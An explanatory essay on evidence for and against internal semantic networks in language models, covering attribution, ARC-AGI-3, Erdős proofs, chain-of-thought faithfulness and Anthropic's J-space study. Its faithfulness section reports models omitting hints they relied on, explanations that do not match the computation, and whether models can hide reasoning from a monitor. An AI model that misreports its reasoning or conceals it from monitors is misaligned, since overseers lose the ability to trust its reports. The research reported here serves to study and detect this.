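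GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared the two models. The researchers also repeated one task, on the parity of sums, with Llama 3. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups these results with a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that models can describe the behaviour that fine-tuning is teaching them. That finding shows a related ability but does not replicate the city experiment.

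### Which documents an answer draws on

Treutlein and colleagues controlled what the model learned about City 50337. For an ordinary language model, researchers have to work backwards from an answer to the documents that made it more likely, which is called training-data attribution. One way would be to remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

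influence(z, q) ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here *z* is a training document and *q* is a question with the model's answer. L measures how badly the model predicts a text, and ∇L(z) measures how a small change in each weight would affect L for the document. The matrix H describes how these effects change as the weights change. A high score means that giving the document slightly more importance in training should make the answer more probable.

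Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used attribution to compare factual questions with reasoning questions. The influential documents often contained the answer to factual questions, while those for reasoning questions tended to show a procedure for solving problems of that kind. For example, a page that works through 38 + 45 could help a model add 27 and 64 without containing the answer, 91.

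If this is right, the models don't simply retrieve their answers to reasoning questions, because the documents that support those answers don't have to contain them. The procedure inside the model could be a general operation on relations, a set of narrower rules or a pattern of text with blanks. Attribution doesn't show which, because it traces an answer to its sources in the training data, not through the layers that produce it.

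The scores are also rough estimates. The formula is exact only for a tiny change in how much one document counts in training, and only once training has fully settled, but large language models usually stop training before then. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion times a billion entries, so researchers must replace it with a much simpler matrix. They typically score only a sample of the training text, which may leave out the most important document. And if a thousand pages state the same fact, each may get a low score because the model could have learned the fact from any of the others.

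Changing the training data gives more direct evidence. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trained models on abstract, structured data and then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. ("Procedural" refers to this artificial data, not to how-to documents.) The first stage improved the later training. The abstract data contains no facts about the world, so some of what helps a model handle knowledge must be separable from the knowledge itself.

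### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, is among the most demanding recent tests of unfamiliar rules. Players have to experiment to learn what each object does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

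The lower score comes from the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The higher score comes from a harness that also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels it completed, whereas brute-force trial and error would normally need far more.

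The difference between the two scores is a reason to interpret failures cautiously, because a low score can mean that the model lost track of what it had already worked out. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

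The same caution applies to the older tests. GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 more than doubled with worked examples. The taxi model trained on random walks produced some impossible routes, but Beckmann and colleagues later found a mostly accurate map of Manhattan in its activations. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, thinks that basic world models operate in language models alongside shallower heuristics. If so, a wrong answer may only mean that the model relied on a heuristic for that question. A model can therefore fail a test for a semantic network and still have one. Trouble with base 9 also has little bearing on links such as "canary is a bird".

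Astra's success is just as hard to trace to an internal structure. It kept notes, in a compact notation of its own, on where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. One entry reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which means the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. ARC Prize reasonably describes such notes as symbolic world models, but because they are written down, a model can read the player's position from them and doesn't need to track it in its activations.

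In a third setup, Astra could also run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. A Python search then produced the finished route. The games came with no instructions, so Astra still had to work out the rules well enough to write the programs. But a correct route is evidence that Astra can describe a world and build tools for it, which it could do with or without an internal network of concepts.

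### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics are the clearest case of questions whose answers the training text can't supply, because they have no known solution, whereas even an unfamiliar game has one that its designers know. The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website about them, chose 68 important and difficult ones that were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how five models did on them.

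Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, Astra solved 3 more. Most of the remaining problems were still unsolved after two to five attempts each.

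No solution to any of the 68 problems was known in August 2026, so Astra can't have copied one. This is strong evidence against the view that language models can only reproduce answers from their training text, at least for these five problems. It is weaker evidence of originality. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed. Astra could also consult 476,000 mathematics papers offline, none later than 2022.

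Another project, First Proof, uses problems that its contributors have solved but whose proofs they have never published, so each problem has a solution that is not in the training text. Expert referees grade the answers. In the second round, at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems.

None of these proofs shows that a model found it by following links between concepts, because a proof checker verifies only the proof, not how the model found it. During an attempt on an Erdős problem, the model could write long chains of reasoning, run calculations, hand parts of the work to copies of itself and try again after Lean rejected a step. Communications of the ACM describes a similar cycle in Google's AlphaProof, which generated new attempts until one passed the checker. With enough tries and a reliable checker, a system can find a correct proof even if most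 of its ideas are wrong. The number of possible proofs is far too large for blind search, so something must guide the attempts, but narrow rules about which technique tends to suit which problem might be enough.

Each step of a Lean proof follows from earlier ones by explicit rules, so the finished text is a graph of statements linked by inferences. Astra took 15 hours or more to produce that graph for each problem in the official run. The Erdős results don't test whether a model can use a semantic network to answer in a single pass through its layers, as in the question about Dallas.

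Open problems also become less useful as a test once somebody solves them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. All the models Epoch AI had tested by then were trained on text that predates these solutions. Later models may well learn the solutions from their training text, and a correct proof of problem 126 from one of those models could then have come from that text.

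## Does the reasoning that a model writes out show the computation inside?

When someone asks whether a canary breathes, a model may write that a canary is a bird, that birds are animals and that animals breathe. This text follows the canary network link by link, but it may not record what happened in the activations. Training text contains many explanations of this kind, so a model could produce one by predicting each sentence from those before it, even if it had recalled at the start that canaries breathe.

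The written steps can still affect the answer, because they become part of the text that the model processes next. That is why writing them out helped GPT-4o so much on two-hop questions. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer, and a chain of thought can be useful without being faithful.

### Carrying a one

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their attribution graph has two main parallel paths. One estimates the sum from the rough sizes of the two numbers and gets a value near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

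When the researchers asked how it got 95, the model described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. Neither path in the graph carries a one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote, and separately learned to add because adding helped it predict text.

The model gave this explanation after it had answered, so the explanation can't have influenced the sum. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" first, later tokens could have used that text, and the school method might have become part of the computation. The example is therefore stronger evidence against trusting a model's later explanation of a single pass through its layers than against trusting written reasoning in general.

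### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers test written reasoning by looking for influences on the answer that the text leaves out. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in prompts and checked whether reasoning models mentioned the hints they relied on. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that the rate of disclosure was often below 20%, although it was substantially higher in some settings. Text that omits the hint can look like an argument that leads from the question to the answer, even though the hint supplied the answer.

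If a model doesn't mention a hint it used, its written steps aren't necessarily all false, since it could also have worked through the problem. Brauer and colleagues also cite an argument by Emmons and colleagues that models have trouble hiding their reasoning from a monitor when a task is too hard to do without written steps. The hint tests don't cover such tasks, because the hint gives the model an easier way to reach the answer.

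Other researchers change the written steps and measure the effect. In a 2025 study described in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. In another 2025 study, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps that open reasoning models wrote had minimal effect on their answers to maths questions. Removing half of the steps barely lowered performance.

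But by that count, 40% to 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect. A step with no measurable effect may correctly state something the model had already worked out, or repeat an earlier step. The Arizona result is harder to reconcile with faithful reasoning. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, and that the written tokens make a good answer easier to retrieve, much as mumbling may jog a person's memory. This hypothesis is close to the text-transformation account, but it doesn't specify what happens in the activations during retrieval.

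Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that some earlier criticism from Apple researchers reflected a training quirk in now-obsolete models. Outsiders can't easily check whether newer models reason more faithfully, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought. When an OpenAI model solved a famous geometry problem in May 2026, the company released a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning.

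### Sums worked out over dots

A model can also compute in steps while writing nothing meaningful. Brauer and colleagues gave two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions followed by filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers 1, 2, 3. The models then had to answer immediately. The table shows their accuracy without filler and with a helpful amount of it.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
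|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter in the name of a place or element | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler placed before the question didn't help. The dots contain no information about the problem, but the model computes a new activation for each one, and those activations can draw on the question when the question comes first. Some of the best published results for latent reasoning also depend on filler. In Greenblatt's tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored 34% on three-hop questions with 300 counting tokens and 18% without them.

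The researchers examined the activations at the dots with the logit lens, which converts an activation into a ranking of the model's vocabulary, as Geva and colleagues had done for Iron Man. One question asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, which is 74 + 6 = 80. In DeepSeek V3, the first number in such sums was easiest to read at the first few dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum then appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

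The answer depends on these activations. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the keys and values at 100 dots from the first question into the second. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th among the model's candidate answers to the second, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. Most copies shifted the answer only partly, perhaps because the model still had access to the second question's text.

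When the model solved the equations with dots instead of written working, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as when it answered immediately, but were spread over many positions. With written working, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it, so the written steps matched the order of the computation on this task. However, the worked examples in the prompt imposed a fixed format, and the match may be less clear when a model chooses its own.

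These experiments show that a model can reason in steps without writing them out, but they reveal only a short calculation, in which the model retrieves two stored numbers and adds them. They don't show whether the fact about tungsten is part of a larger network.

### Reading the graph of an argument

A proof often has branches that a list of sentences conceals. In Zhong, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *From Chains to DAGs*, the researchers looked for this branching in the activations. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, has arrows that never form a loop. Most of the experiments used ProofWriter, a collection of puzzles made of simple facts and rules. In one of them, Fiona is cold, and the rules lead to the conclusion that she is nice:

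cold → green → young → smart → red → nice

Each node is a whole statement, such as "Fiona is green", and each arrow runs from a premise to a conclusion it supports. The real graph has more arrows than this line shows. For example, "green" is also a premise for "smart" and for "nice".

The researchers gave a model all the facts and rules followed by one statement from the proof, then averaged the activations over that statement to get a vector *z*. They trained three linear probes on these vectors:

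- **Depth** is a statement's place in the longest chain that leads from it to the conclusion. The probe computes w·z.
- **Distance** is the number of steps on the longest path between two statements. The probe uses the size of the differences between their vectors, |z_u − z_v|.
- **Adjacency** is whether an arrow joins two statements directly, in either direction. This probe also uses |z_u − z_v|.

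To draw a graph, the researchers used the last two probes to place the arrows and the depth probe to set their directions. Their main results come from Qwen3 models, and they found a similar pattern in four other models, including Llama 3.2 3B and the 32-billion-parameter K2-Think. All three properties were easiest to read in the middle layers. In one proof traced through Qwen3-14B, the graph started out jumbled, but by layer 22 it contained five of the six correct arrows and few wrong ones.

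The probes clearly outperformed three controls. One gave the model each statement without the facts and rules, another replaced the activations with simple word features, and the third shuffled the labels. The activations therefore contain context-dependent information about the proof. The probes also worked best at later layers for statements deep in the proof than for shallow statements, as one would expect if the model applied the rules step by step.

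But the recovered graph may contain less information than it seems to. In the test data, 90% of statement pairs one level apart had an arrow between them, compared with at most 11% of pairs further apart. A probe that had learned only how many rules it takes to reach each statement could therefore place most of the arrows correctly. The researchers also gave the model the intermediate conclusions, one at a time. The result therefore shows that a model represents roughly where "Fiona is young" belongs in the graph once it reads that sentence, but not that it would derive the sentence to reach "Fiona is nice".

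Zhong and colleagues found some causal evidence by intervening on Qwen3-4B while it wrote out its reasoning. At the places where it mentioned statements from the proof, they pushed the layer-21 activations in the direction that moved the probes' readings closer to the correct graph. The number of correct answers rose from 47 out of 363 to between 63 and 73, depending on the settings.

The improvement is modest, and the push depends on knowing the correct proof, so it may have given the model part of the solution. The researchers report no comparison with random pushes of the same size. The experiment is therefore better evidence that activations reflect the order of an argument than that the model reasons by following a graph. Also, the arrows mean "helps to prove", whereas the links in a semantic network relate concepts.

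### Concepts that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, provides stronger evidence for individual steps. Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal concepts that a model could put into words, including those it never mentions in its answer. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation would affect the words the model produces now or later.

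For each layer ℓ, they calculated the rates of change between an activation *h* at one position *t* and the final-layer activations at that position and later ones, *t′*. They averaged these over positions and 1,000 varied texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Multiplying an activation by this matrix, and then converting the result into word scores as the model does after its last layer, gives a ranked list of words. The averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves a direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation that points along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to say "spider" when an occasion arises.

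An activation usually contains about 25 of these directions at a meaningful strength. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activation built from such a small set. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, so most of what the model represents is outside it.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. The researchers then exchanged "spider" for "ant". With *V* holding the two words' directions, the edit is

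c = V⁺h,  h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here *V*⁺, the pseudoinverse of *V*, gives the amounts *c* of the two directions in the activation, and σ swaps those amounts. The rest of the activation stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 two-hop questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. The spider swap worked at layers about 17% earlier than the answer swap, so the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number of legs.

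The researchers also found each bridge concept by another method, averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They split the resulting vector into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions, even though it carried about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers kept the concept's J-space values fixed. In these questions, the part inside the J-space, which is the reportable part, therefore has most of the concept's causal effect on the answer.

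If a model uses a semantic network, several relations should share one node. The Texas–California swap had not tested this, so the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. All three answers changed to match China. In a larger set covering countries, months, animals and number words, the ordinary swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials and a double-strength swap in 101. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, possibly because the model represents small numbers in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

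The successful edits are hard to explain with separate rules for each pair of words, since the same edit redirects several relations. They are evidence for shared nodes and intermediate steps, two important parts of the relational account, but they don't show how the nodes are linked. The lens makes "spider" and "8" readable without describing the later computation that connects them. That computation could use a general link for "number of legs" or a collection of rules about particular animals. The finding therefore shows that the model uses the concepts the lens reads, but not that they form a full semantic network.

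### What stays outside

The researchers call the J-space a global workspace, after a theory in neuroscience in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available to many processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) ask whether this workspace is conscious, which is a separate question from whether the model follows relations.

Much of the model's processing doesn't depend on this workspace. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage that never named its language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed the question.

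| Task | Normal result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Yes |

The model needs information about the language for all five tasks, but only the first three use the reportable copy. If the researchers had tested only whether the model could continue the passage, they would have concluded that "Spanish" in the J-space had no effect on its behaviour.

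They also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position over a range of layers. Accuracy on multi-hop questions fell almost to zero with the widest range, but the model could still judge sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and extract answers from a passage. Anthropic says that recalling simple facts doesn't need the J-space, yet performance also dropped sharply on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. The difference between recalling one fact and combining several therefore doesn't fully explain which tasks need the J-space.

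The model's performance on school maths problems was much less affected when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model storing in its written steps what it would otherwise hold in the workspace. This gives written reasoning a real function, but it can replace only the intermediate results the model writes down.

Processing outside the J-space may also help explain unfaithful accounts. When a model continued text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines at about the right place, yet no character count appeared in the J-space, and swapping counts there had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the count appeared in the J-space, and swapping it changed the answer. A model may therefore be able to report a result without having access to the process that normally uses it. If the two paths that add 36 and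 59 work like the line breaks, the model would have to get its explanation from somewhere else, such as the many descriptions of carrying a one in its training text. Nobody has yet tested this on the addition example.
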